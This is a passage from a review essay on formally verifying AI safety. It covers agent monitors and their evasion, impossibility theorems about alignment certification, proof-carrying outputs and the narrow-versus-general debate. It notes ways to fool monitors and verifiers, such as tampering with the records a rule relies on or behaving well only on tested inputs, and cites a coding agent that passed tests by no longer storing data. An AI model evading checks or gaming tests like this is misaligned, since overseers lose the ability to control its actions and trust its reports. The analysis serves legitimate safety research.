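These rules were supposed to depend on earlier events, but AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals because the user states a task once and cannot speak again. Every risky action therefore looked unapproved, and the rules did no more than a list of forbidden action types would. The recordings also lack timestamps, so no rule could require that an approval be recent.

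Kekatos and colleagues got better results with a more specific rule, which flagged payments only when the recipient did not appear in the account's records. False alarms in banking fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. An attacker could sometimes evade the first version of this rule by influencing the records it relied on, but a stricter version stopped the evasion the researchers tested.

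General rules could still work despite these results. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks whose policy requires agents to ask before changing anything, 52.5% of recorded runs include a user's approval before the change. Rules about approvals could be useful there, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks to test them on. Soteria's airline and retail tasks come from a later version of the same benchmark, so Soteria also had the advantage of clear procedures and users who reply.

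### The price of breadth

He and colleagues spent a few hours writing rules for each set of tasks, producing 24 to 41 formulas per set. At that rate, a company could cover a hundred well-documented services in a few hundred hours. Tasks that have no written policy or that combine several services are harder to cover.

Rules about the flow of information scale better. An agent with 100 tools has 9,900 ways to pass data from one tool to another, and Palumbo and colleagues' rule covers them all once someone has labelled which tools supply untrusted or sensitive data and which send data outside. But the rule would also stop a user from answering a supplier's proposal using figures from an internal budget. Someone would then have to write an exception, and each exception could introduce an error into the policy.

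Labels can also be wrong or impossible to assign. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes that in open environments, the link between what sensors detect and the concepts used in rules is often incomplete. A rule about pedestrians is only as reliable as the component that recognises them. Software agents have a similar problem with tools that run code, because a single call can do almost anything, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will cause harm.

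False alarms add up over long tasks. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each legitimate action, a task with ten actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and a task with a hundred has a 63% chance. Tsai and Hariri's driving monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. A blocked agent may find another way to finish, but if users keep running into false alarms, the developer will be tempted to loosen the rules.

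Some tasks also have no safe place to stop. A car can usually stop safely, though not on a level crossing, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. For a software agent, doing nothing is often safe before the first irreversible step but may not be afterwards. For example, an agent might change a traveller's flight by cancelling the old booking and then making a new one. If the monitor blocks the second step, the traveller is left without a flight, even though every action the agent took may have followed the rules.

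Soteria can rule out some of these outcomes in advance. Its contract for a cancellation, for example, requires the booking to end up either cancelled or unchanged, and the verifier checks that the plan never gets stuck. But the proof depends on an accurate description of how each tool behaves. If a tool returns a result that contradicts its description, the proof no longer applies, so Soteria aborts the task. By then the agent may already have cancelled the old flight.

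## Do impossibility theorems show that only narrow systems can be certified?

The limit on what a monitor can predict about arbitrary code follows from classical theorems about algorithms. Several papers from 2026 use such theorems to conclude that nobody can certify a general AI system, or that only narrow systems can stay certified permanently. The classical theorems are correct, but these conclusions depend on further steps, some of which fail.

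### Rice's theorem

In 1953, H. G. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs have it and others lack it. Having fewer than 100 lines is a property of the program's text, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and it is easy to check.

The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Now suppose someone has a checker that always correctly predicts whether a program will issue a payment. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program T that does two things in order:

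1. Run M on w in isolation and throw away the result.
2. Issue a payment.

T issues a payment exactly when M stops on w, so the checker's answer about T would reveal whether M stops on w. No algorithm can determine this for every M and w, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument works for other properties, with a different action in step 2.

### From networks to Turing-complete systems

A ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs is too simple for Rice's theorem to apply. Verifying it is NP-complete, so it is hard in the worst case but always possible given enough time. Verifying transformers, the networks behind language models, is harder because they can read texts of varying length.

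Theorists usually study the simplified question of whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. If "accept" stands for "give a forbidden answer", a proof that it accepts none is a safety proof. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) showed that the answer depends on text length and on the precision of the arithmetic. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studied transformers with hard attention, in which each position takes information from exactly one other position instead of averaging over many.

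| System | Length of input | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Fixed | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder, precision can grow | Up to a stated limit | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder, fixed precision | Any | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Hard-attention transformer | Any | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer encoder, precision can grow | Any | Undecidable |
| Turing-complete system | Any | Undecidable for every property that Rice's theorem covers |

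NEXPTIME contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains those it can solve with an exponential amount of memory. The second row applies when the problem's size includes the value of the length limit. If the size includes only the limit's number of digits, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

Bergsträßer and colleagues get their EXPSPACE result by building a transformer that checks a counter. With four bits, the transformer accepts only texts that count from 0000 to 1111, because it uses attention to find the entry before each number and check that it is one smaller. They extend this idea to build transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. At n = 6, that is more than 10¹⁹ symbols. EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no fast algorithm, whereas NP-complete problems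 might have one that nobody has found.

Nobody will ever type a text that long, and real models have a maximum input length. The second and fifth rows of the table concern the same kind of transformer, and limiting the input length changes the problem from undecidable to NP-complete. Bergsträßer and colleagues also found an easier class of hard-attention transformers, and they suggest looking for others that cannot encode such large counters.

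A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that a program can, given unlimited time and memory. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) classifies transformers as Turing-complete when they use softmax, the standard way of turning attention scores into weights. Deployed models have limited memory, so the result applies to an idealised version of them.

### Agarwal's three-way conflict

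Ayushi Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, applies these results to alignment. Agarwal considers a procedure that examines an AI system and declares it aligned or unaligned, and defines three properties the procedure might have:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Generality: its certificates cover the full, unbounded input domain, and it certifies every aligned system.
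- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

The main theorem is that no procedure can have all three properties, although a procedure can have any two. Agarwal proves this with three lemmas, each showing that two of the properties rule out the third.

A procedure that is both sound and general cannot be tractable, because it would have to solve the hard problems in the table. This is the best-supported lemma, though it assumes that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm.

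The argument that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be general is much weaker. It needs two networks that give the same output on every input, one aligned and the other misaligned. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes a network's internals but not its outputs. Agarwal argues that internals matter because they determine how a system behaves in new conditions, but these two networks agree on every input, so they also behave identically in new conditions. The evidence Agarwal cites includes models that agree on their training data but diverge elsewhere. The theorem's conditions also conflict, because one requires alignment to depend only on a system's outputs and another requires two systems with identical outputs to differ in alignment. The subtitle of a revised version, *No Certificate for Alignment*, mentions two impossibilities instead of three.

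The remaining lemma concerns procedures with limited running time, which can observe a system's outputs on only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems, one aligned and one misaligned, that agree on all of them but differ elsewhere. The procedure has the same evidence about both systems, so it gives both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

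This argument applies to a verifier that can only run the system, but one that reads the weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as with the small ReLU networks discussed earlier. Finite observation is a separate assumption from limited running time, although Agarwal treats it as a consequence.

Agarwal's definition of generality combines two requirements, and Agarwal notes that dropping either one makes certification possible again. A developer can narrow the input domain, or keep the full domain and accept a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" for a safe system, as many practical verifiers do.

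### The claim that certified systems must stop being general

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) goes further in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concluding that only systems that are no longer general can receive lasting certification. The argument depends on two different definitions of "narrow".

Under the first definition, a narrow system works with "continuous or decidable logical structures", such as the arithmetic of real numbers, while a general one can express any computable function. A programmable calculator with unlimited memory would be general, and a ReLU network would be narrow. Gumbau Mezquita describes universal certification of narrow systems as tractable, but verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This worst-case hardness doesn't prevent certification of particular networks, since single-step proofs exist for the aircraft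 networks.

The second definition concerns systems that modify themselves. A system is static once the function it computes stops changing, and Gumbau Mezquita equates static systems with narrow ones. A language model with frozen weights would therefore be narrow even if it answered questions on every subject. A thermostat whose software kept changing would not be static, so it could not have a lasting certificate.

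The central theorem concerns an update rule that turns any program into its next version. The new version's behaviour may depend only on the old version's behaviour, and the rule must make at least one safe program unsafe. A program that never answers must count as unsafe and remain so after the update. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita proves this by applying Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status after the update.

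The theorem holds, but Gumbau Mezquita then infers that a system can have a lasting certificate only if it eventually stops changing. A small counterexample shows that this does not follow. Call a program safe if it answers every whole number from 0 upwards with either 0 or 1, and let the update rule be:

- The new answer to 0 is five times the product of the old answers to 7 and 8.
- The new answer to any other number y is the old answer to y − 1.

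A system can change at every update and still be certified forever. For example, suppose a program initially outputs 1 for input 0 and 0 for every other input, and each update moves the 1 to the next input. The program never outputs 1 for both 7 and 8, so the product of those two outputs is always 0 and every version is safe. A short induction proves this for all versions.

The rule meets all the theorem's conditions. For example, it turns the safe program that always answers 1 into one that answers 5 to the input 0. No algorithm can predict the rule's effect on every program, but a certificate for this system only has to cover the versions this system will go through.

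Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can certify one fixed, finite system, and that the theorem may no longer apply if developers restrict which modifications a system can make, though this reduces its capacity for self-improvement. The size of that reduction is an engineering question outside the theorem's scope.

The paper also argues that a supervisor capable of checking a general AI must itself be general, so it needs its own supervisor, which needs another, and so on without end. This argument applies to a supervisor that has to predict everything the AI might do. A Simplex monitor only checks the next action against a fixed rule, so it can be much simpler than the system it controls.

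Another theorem in the paper shows that a system can fool any verifier that inspects a finite set of inputs chosen in advance by behaving well on only those inputs. The system in the proof misbehaves on all other inputs, so a few random tests from a wider range would probably expose it. Random tests would be much less likely to catch a system that misbehaved on only one hidden input.

### Großmann's more limited claim

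In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that the complexity theorems describe worst cases, but considers those theorems relevant because a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases.

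That argument confuses two kinds of worst case. A guarantee for one system has to cover the worst input to that system, while the complexity theorems are about the worst system a verifier might be given. If a system is easy to verify, a proof about it covers every input, including the worst.

Großmann's argument about specifications is stronger. A developer can write a rule that restricts an agent to a list of approved actions, but human values are much harder to write down because people disagree about them and they change over time, partly in response to AI. Whether an action is harmful can also depend on facts nobody knows yet. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company improve a protein interaction, and a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction appears later. Nobody could have written the relevant rule in advance, so a faster verifier would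 not have helped.

### Proving one system instead of all systems

Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that a chatbot never writes more than 1,000 tokens in one reply. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it obeys this limit. But the developer can add a counter to the software that runs the model and end each reply at 1,000 tokens. A short proof then covers every possible prompt, whatever the model's size or training. Developers of verified software use the same approach on a larger scale when they write a program together with its proof.

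The chatbot in this example is general by any ordinary definition and its input domain is all text, but the certified property is narrow. Similarly, a monitor can guarantee that a general agent never sends confidential data to untrusted addresses, provided the monitor sees every message and the data is labeled correctly. The theorems therefore do not rule out certificates for general systems, even certificates that cover every input. How useful such a certificate is depends on how much of what people mean by "safe" the developer can express as a rule.

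Real computers also have finite memory, so a program running on one without new input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. An algorithm could in principle decide which by running the program and watching for a repeated state, so the halting problem is decidable for these programs. But this method is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

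In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding undecidability by building AI only from machines that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. This matters if a system might rebuild itself into any configuration, but a developer who certifies one product needs a proof only for the machines it will run on.

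Knowing that a program always halts does not help much if its input domain is unlimited. Consider a program that takes a number y, runs a machine M on an input w for at most y steps, and issues a payment if M has halted by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether it issues a payment for some y means deciding whether M ever halts on w, which is the halting problem.

### What remains of the impossibility claims

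No algorithm can correctly decide, for every AI system a company might submit to a regulator, whether that system is safe. Developers therefore have to build systems that come with a proof of safety, or put unproven models behind a monitor that has one.

Training does not produce a proof along with the model. The theorems do not show that trained networks are among the cases that are hard to verify, but verifiers' results on even small vision transformers give little reason to assume that large ones are easy to verify.

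Agents that run code can encounter the undecidable case in everyday use, because a user can ask for a program that nobody has analysed. Großmann cites a 2021 result by Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. A monitor can still refuse any program without a safety proof, or run such programs without access to anything valuable, but these restrictions will block some harmless programs or make them less useful.

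*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that, under general conditions, any impossibility result for perfect safety also applies to safety with a small tolerated error. This cannot be true for every kind of tolerance. If the tolerated error is a failure rate over a known distribution of inputs, enough independent tests without a failure can bound that rate, however complex the system is.

### Do the theorems give a rate of decline?

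None of these theorems predicts how quickly a guarantee weakens as a particular system takes on more tasks or kinds of input. Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed to solve the hardest problems grows with problem size, not how broad a system is. A broader system may be easier to verify than a narrow one if its designers built it to be easy to verify.

The query bound from Smayan Agarwal's team (unrelated to the three-way conflict above) comes closest to giving a rate at which certification gets harder, since the number of queries needed for certainty grows exponentially with the length of the text. But the bound applies only to a verifier limited to running the model, not to one that can use the weights or the structure of the inputs.

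The program that runs M for y steps shows why a general rate is unlikely. If y is at most a million, a verifier can settle whether the program ever pays by running M for a million steps. Doubling the limit at most doubles the work. With no limit, the question can become undecidable, which could not be predicted from the steady increase in work. If M is simple enough, though, a short proof settles the question for every y.

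## Can a general AI's products be proved safe instead of the AI itself?

An AI system that nobody can verify may still be able to write a program that anyone can verify. The method has four steps:

1. People write a specification of what the program must do.
2. The AI writes the program, along with a formal proof that it meets the specification.
3. A proof checker tests whether each step of the proof follows from earlier ones.
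4. The user runs the program only if the checker accepts the proof.

Soteria's verified plans for tool-using agents are one example. The AI's honesty and skill affect how often it produces an acceptable proof, but not whether an accepted proof is valid. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof-writing one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the model try again. The checker can be a small program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

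When a proof is about a program the AI wrote, the guarantee covers only that program's inputs, so it doesn't matter that the AI itself may accept any text. An untrusted AI can still cheat if it also writes the specification, since it can then prove something trivial. Proof languages also let an author add axioms, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything, so the user needs to see which axioms a proof relies on.

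### How one proof covers every list

The programs people want to verify often have infinitely many possible inputs. A routine that sorts numbers, for example, has to work on lists of any length. One simple routine has two rules:

- Leave an empty list as it is.
- For any other list, set aside the first number, sort the rest, and put the number back just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none.

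The specification also has two parts. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Without the second part, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

The proof is by induction. The routine is clearly correct for an empty list. Suppose it is correct for every list of n numbers. Given a list of n + 1, it sets one number aside, sorts the other n correctly by assumption, and inserts the number it set aside. Every number before the insertion point is smaller than the inserted number, and every number after it is at least as large, so the result is in order. The routine has not lost or added any numbers. It is therefore correct for lists of length n + 1, and so for every length.

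Testing could not show this, because twenty different numbers can appear in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and even testing all of them would not cover lists of 21 numbers.

The proof is short because the routine treats every list the same way. A table of a million random answers has no pattern, so checking it requires reading every entry, even though its input domain is finite. A neural network trained to sort lists is between the two. It has a formula, but training does not usually produce a rule that carries over from n numbers to n + 1, so a verifier has to split the problem into cases.

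AI systems have already produced larger programs with proofs of this kind. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a data compression program written in the proof language Lean. Its central theorem is that compressing any data at any compression setting and then decompressing it returns the original. According to the blog kirancodes.me, ten AI agents built the program and proved it correct. The theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

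### The 123-library project

Proofs about real software used to take enormous effort. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many varied inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Claude turned these tests into theorems about every input up to a size limit.

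EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for each of 239 test programs, no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs under that size has more than 150 million digits.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

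The comparison with seL4 shows how much easier proofs have become to produce, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. Most of the 123-library proofs show only that the code does not crash, so a library that always returned the wrong answer could still pass. In one case, Claude proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

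The guarantees are also limited to single-threaded test programs running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, for which the same source code becomes different machine code and needs a new proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the first published machine-checked proof covering everything a Linux process does while running an ordinary x86 program. Both projects verify machine code directly, so neither proof depends on the compiler being correct.

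### When the specification is wrong

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work and risk lie in the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise one of the company's software packages in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They consider the bugs real and the method valuable, but point out that a proof about a formal model of the code does not establish that the code is correct unless someone also shows that the model matches the code.

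An incomplete specification can be worse than a missing proof, because an AI may exploit the gap. Lorica mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test. A proof would have caught this only if the specification required the database to keep what users put in it.

Specifications are easiest to get right in mathematics. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A mathematician can trust the result without reading the whole proof, after checking that the final statement, its definitions and its axioms are the intended ones.

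### Controllers and the outside world

A controller for a physical machine also needs a description of the machine and its surroundings. Suppose an AI designs a heating controller that must keep a room within 10 degrees of a target. Engineers establish that, each minute, the controller reduces the error to at most 80% of its previous size, while open doors and weather add at most 1 degree. An error of e then becomes at most

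0.8e + 1.

If the error e is at most 10 degrees and doors and weather add at most 1 degree, the next error is at most 9. The room therefore stays within the limit forever, by the same kind of induction as for the sorting routine. If doors and weather can add 3 degrees, the next error could be 11 and the proof fails. Even a perfect proof depends on the 1-degree figure, which comes from measurement.

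For more complicated machines, the hard part is finding a quantity that stays within bounds. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes training a neural network to find it and having a small trusted program check the result. Verifiers can already check some certificates of this type. In the verification competition, they did so for controllers with two to six state variables.

Dalrymple and colleagues extend this approach to AI systems in general and call it "guaranteed safe AI". A verifier uses the world model to work out the effects of the system's actions, then checks whether a specification allows them. They argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for dangerous systems. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

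Dalrymple and colleagues accept full proofs, proven limits on the probability of harm, and estimates of such limits that approach the true value as the verifier does more computation. Their scale of verification methods starts at level 0, which provides no quantitative guarantee.

Uncertainty about the world model can add far more risk than the proof's bound allows, just as untested conditions can with a statistical bound. If a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million, but the model has a 2% chance of being wrong in some way that matters, the overall bound is about 2%, and even lowering the proof's limit to zero would barely improve it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several world models, or a cautious one that allows for a wider range of outcomes than will really occur. In the heating example, engineers could assume disturbances of up to 2 degrees, and the proof would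 only just succeed. A more cautious model is less likely to be wrong, but it makes the specification harder to prove.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since mid-2024, in a programme that Dalrymple originally led. ARIA first planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

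The agency has since cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway (ARIA, 2025). Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers also began to look less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

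In May 2026, Ammann still described convincing demonstrations as a goal for the programme before it ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The main real-world success that Ammann cites is an older one, the HACMS programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In HACMS, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. This is good evidence that verified software can resist hackers, but much weaker evidence for guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world.

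### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2024, Andrew Dickson criticized two related proposals, one by Dalrymple and colleagues and the other by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. His main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that worry people involve the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

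Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary world models. To predict whether a new virus will harm people, a model would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need accurate starting data. Researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so a whole brain at that level of detail would require more than a billion terabytes.

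Some kinds of harm are also hard to define. A true statement or an authentic photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know the context in which people will use a reply.

Omohundro replied in the discussion beneath the critique that you can prove something about a system without simulating it in full. Physicists can prove that an ideal spring conserves energy, which limits its motion forever, without calculating that motion step by step. Another participant doubted that such simplifications exist for minds built from neural networks. That doubt seems justified, given how little structure verifiers have found even in small transformers.

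Omohundro's reply about DNA was stronger. A synthesis machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approved authority, and its hardware could erase its cryptographic keys if someone tampered with it. The machine would then not have to predict whether a sequence is harmful. Engineers can specify "refuses unsigned sequences" much more easily than "causes no harm". But biologists still have to decide which sequences to approve, and a proof that the machine follows its rule does not show that they decided correctly.

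Omohundro also gave the example of bridges, which engineers build safely by following established design rules. An AI could prove that its bridge design follows those rules. Another participant objected that the rules assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand, so a designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a fault that the rules do not cover. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and argued that this makes better formal models more urgent.

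The same problem affects software that interacts with other systems. One participant asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of ordinary requests. The proof would need an accurate model of every server the program might contact. Even a model of one's own computer can be incomplete. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until neighbouring bits change, which cannot happen in the usual mathematical model of memory.

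Other defenders said that Dickson had set the standard too high, because the proposal allows a small, proven probability of failure. Dickson answered that even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be unacceptable, and that proving a useful bound would require almost as much modelling as proving complete safety. A bound of one in a billion would avoid the first objection, but the second applies to any bound that depends on predicting biology.

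Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with modelling the world. The results from 2026 fit that expectation, since the large successes are in mathematics and software, where people already had precise models. Dickson also doubted that users could tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann lists this as an open problem for the programme.

### Which outputs can carry a useful proof?

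| Output | What people must specify | What they must model | Is a useful proof realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorem | The statement, definitions and axioms | Nothing physical | Yes |
| Code that compresses or reads files | Correct results and forbidden errors | The processor and operating system | Yes |
| Heating or braking controller | Limits on a few measured quantities | The machine, its sensors and disturbances | Yes, under stated conditions |
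| Control software for a DNA synthesiser | Which sequences it may make | The device and ways to tamper with it | Yes for obeying the list, no for whether the list is safe |
| Medical advice | Acceptable risks and benefits for a patient | The patient's body and behaviour | Not for the advice as a whole |
| Political message | What counts as misleading or harmful | Readers and how they will share it | No |

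A better AI prover helps most in the first three rows, where people can write down what they want and describe the relevant conditions. In the last two rows, it could prove theorems about a model of the patient or the public, but nobody knows how to build a model accurate enough for those theorems to guarantee safety.

Proofs about parts of such an output can still be useful. An AI could write a dose calculator for a hospital and prove that it never recommends more than the maximum dose in a published table for a patient's weight and kidney function. Doctors would still have to decide whether the patient needs the drug, and a wrong weight in the patient's record could lead to an overdose.

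## Is it better to build narrow systems or general agents?

A hospital that wants help with prescribing could buy a program that calculates doses of one drug or give a general agent access to its patient records and ordering system. Engineers can prove much more about the calculator, but the agent can do much more of the work. The debate over which to build is hard to follow, partly because people use "narrow" for three different restrictions.

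### Three senses of "narrow"

Some systems are narrow in what they learned. The aircraft networks learned to imitate one set of lookup tables, and they are small enough and have few enough inputs for verifiers to handle.

Some systems are narrow only in how people use them. A publisher might use a general language model only to translate manuals. Test results are informative in this case because the publisher can draw test cases from the same manuals. But the model keeps all its other abilities, and the restriction lasts only as long as users follow it.

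A system can also be narrow in what it is allowed to do. If an agent can read a database but cannot change it, the agent's mistakes cannot damage the database, whatever the model knows or users ask.

A system can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in another. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of translation. Knowing some chemistry, history and psychology helps a system translate well, but its task is only to turn one text into another.

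### A collection of services

Drexler's comprehensive AI services are a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Drexler proposed them as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Some of the services develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. AI agents that write a program along with a proof of its correctness already do a little of this development.

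The safety argument depends on separating development from use. If an agent keeps rewriting itself, the version in use may differ from the one its developers tested. In Drexler's scheme, a development service builds the translator, which then stays fixed until the next release, so testers can examine it at length before it is used. Developers can also limit the information, memory and computing power that each component gets, and have independently built systems check each other's work.

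Drexler does not claim this solves the problem. The same services would make it easier to build a dangerous general agent, and there is no clear boundary between a safe service and an unsafe agent.

### Tool AI

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark urges countries to develop "tool AI" at full speed and to hold back AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive tasks. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Because controllability is part of the definition, the practical question is which systems qualify.

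Tegmark would hold general AI to a quantitative standard, like those in other industries. US drug approval requires percentages for benefits and side effects, and Tegmark puts the failure rate of approved jet engines below one in a million per hour. Under his proposal, developers could not deploy general AI until it met the standard, just as companies cannot sell unapproved drugs.

An engine's failure rate per hour is meaningful because one hour of flight is much like another. A general agent's work varies too much for any hour to be typical, so its failure rate means little until someone specifies the mix of tasks. That mix is easier to specify for a narrow tool.

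Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, also argues for building tools instead of general AI and superintelligence. In Aguirre's view, the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable, but none of them has all three traits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same three traits and describes systems with all of them as the hardest to align or control.

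Aguirre's tools need not be narrow. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, Aguirre accepts even quite general and powerful systems if people make the key decisions and a guarantee limits what the systems do on their own. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a probability together with a reason to believe it. Aguirre admits that giving up general AI would delay cures for diseases.

### Approval for a stated use

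*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) starts from safety engineering, where engineers rate a risk by how likely a hazard is and how severe its consequences would be. Both depend on where people use the system. A wrong number in a short story is harmless, but the same error in a prescription could kill someone. Khlaaf concludes that evaluating the safety of a general model is intractable without an operational design domain, because the model has too many possible applications.

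Khlaaf therefore wants developers and auditors to do a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The written description of the domain would cover the application, the people involved, how harm could occur, the groups at risk of discrimination, and the assets to protect. Khlaaf's sample list has 17 application areas, including law, finance and human health, so a model offered for all of them would need at least 17 assessments.

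Aviation regulators already certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and Khlaaf points out that they have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. EASA's framework for machine learning requires an operational design domain for the learned component. The framework has four parts: an analysis of the system's trustworthiness, assurance of the AI, human factors, and measures to reduce the remaining safety risk.

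*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) notes that the car industry usually builds its domains from scenarios. For aircraft, the paper instead proposes listing the parameters that define the domain and classifying the data the component may encounter. Engineers can then derive requirements for the model and work out how unusual data might affect the rest of the aircraft.

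Medical device manufacturers also seek regulatory approval for a stated intended use. Evidence that software can measure a tumour on a scan does not show that it can choose a treatment.

Janků, Reddel and colleagues argue in *We have no science of safe AI* that safety standards should depend on what a system is capable of rather than what it is used for, because one general model can design aircraft or test drugs depending on its instructions. In their view, a drone built for family photos needs the same scrutiny as a military one if it can carry a heavy payload.

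Both approaches are useful because they address different dangers. A hospital needs to know how often its software gets doses wrong for its own patients, a rate that depends on how the software is used. A government worried about theft or misuse needs to know what the model could do for someone who ignores its intended use.

### The case for general agents

General models often perform better than narrow ones. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe that the most competent AI systems in any particular field are now general, though Tegmark himself argues for tool AI. Even specialised models are typically general models with extra training.

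Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow training. Their task used strings of 64 bits. For each of four simple skills, the network had to determine whether a particular group of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The target skill was to do this for all 16 of those bits together. Extra bits in each input indicated which skill to apply.

Twenty-seven of 40 networks trained on a mixture of all five skills learned the target skill within two billion examples. Another 40 networks were trained on the target skill alone, and none learned it within the same limit, even though every example was relevant.

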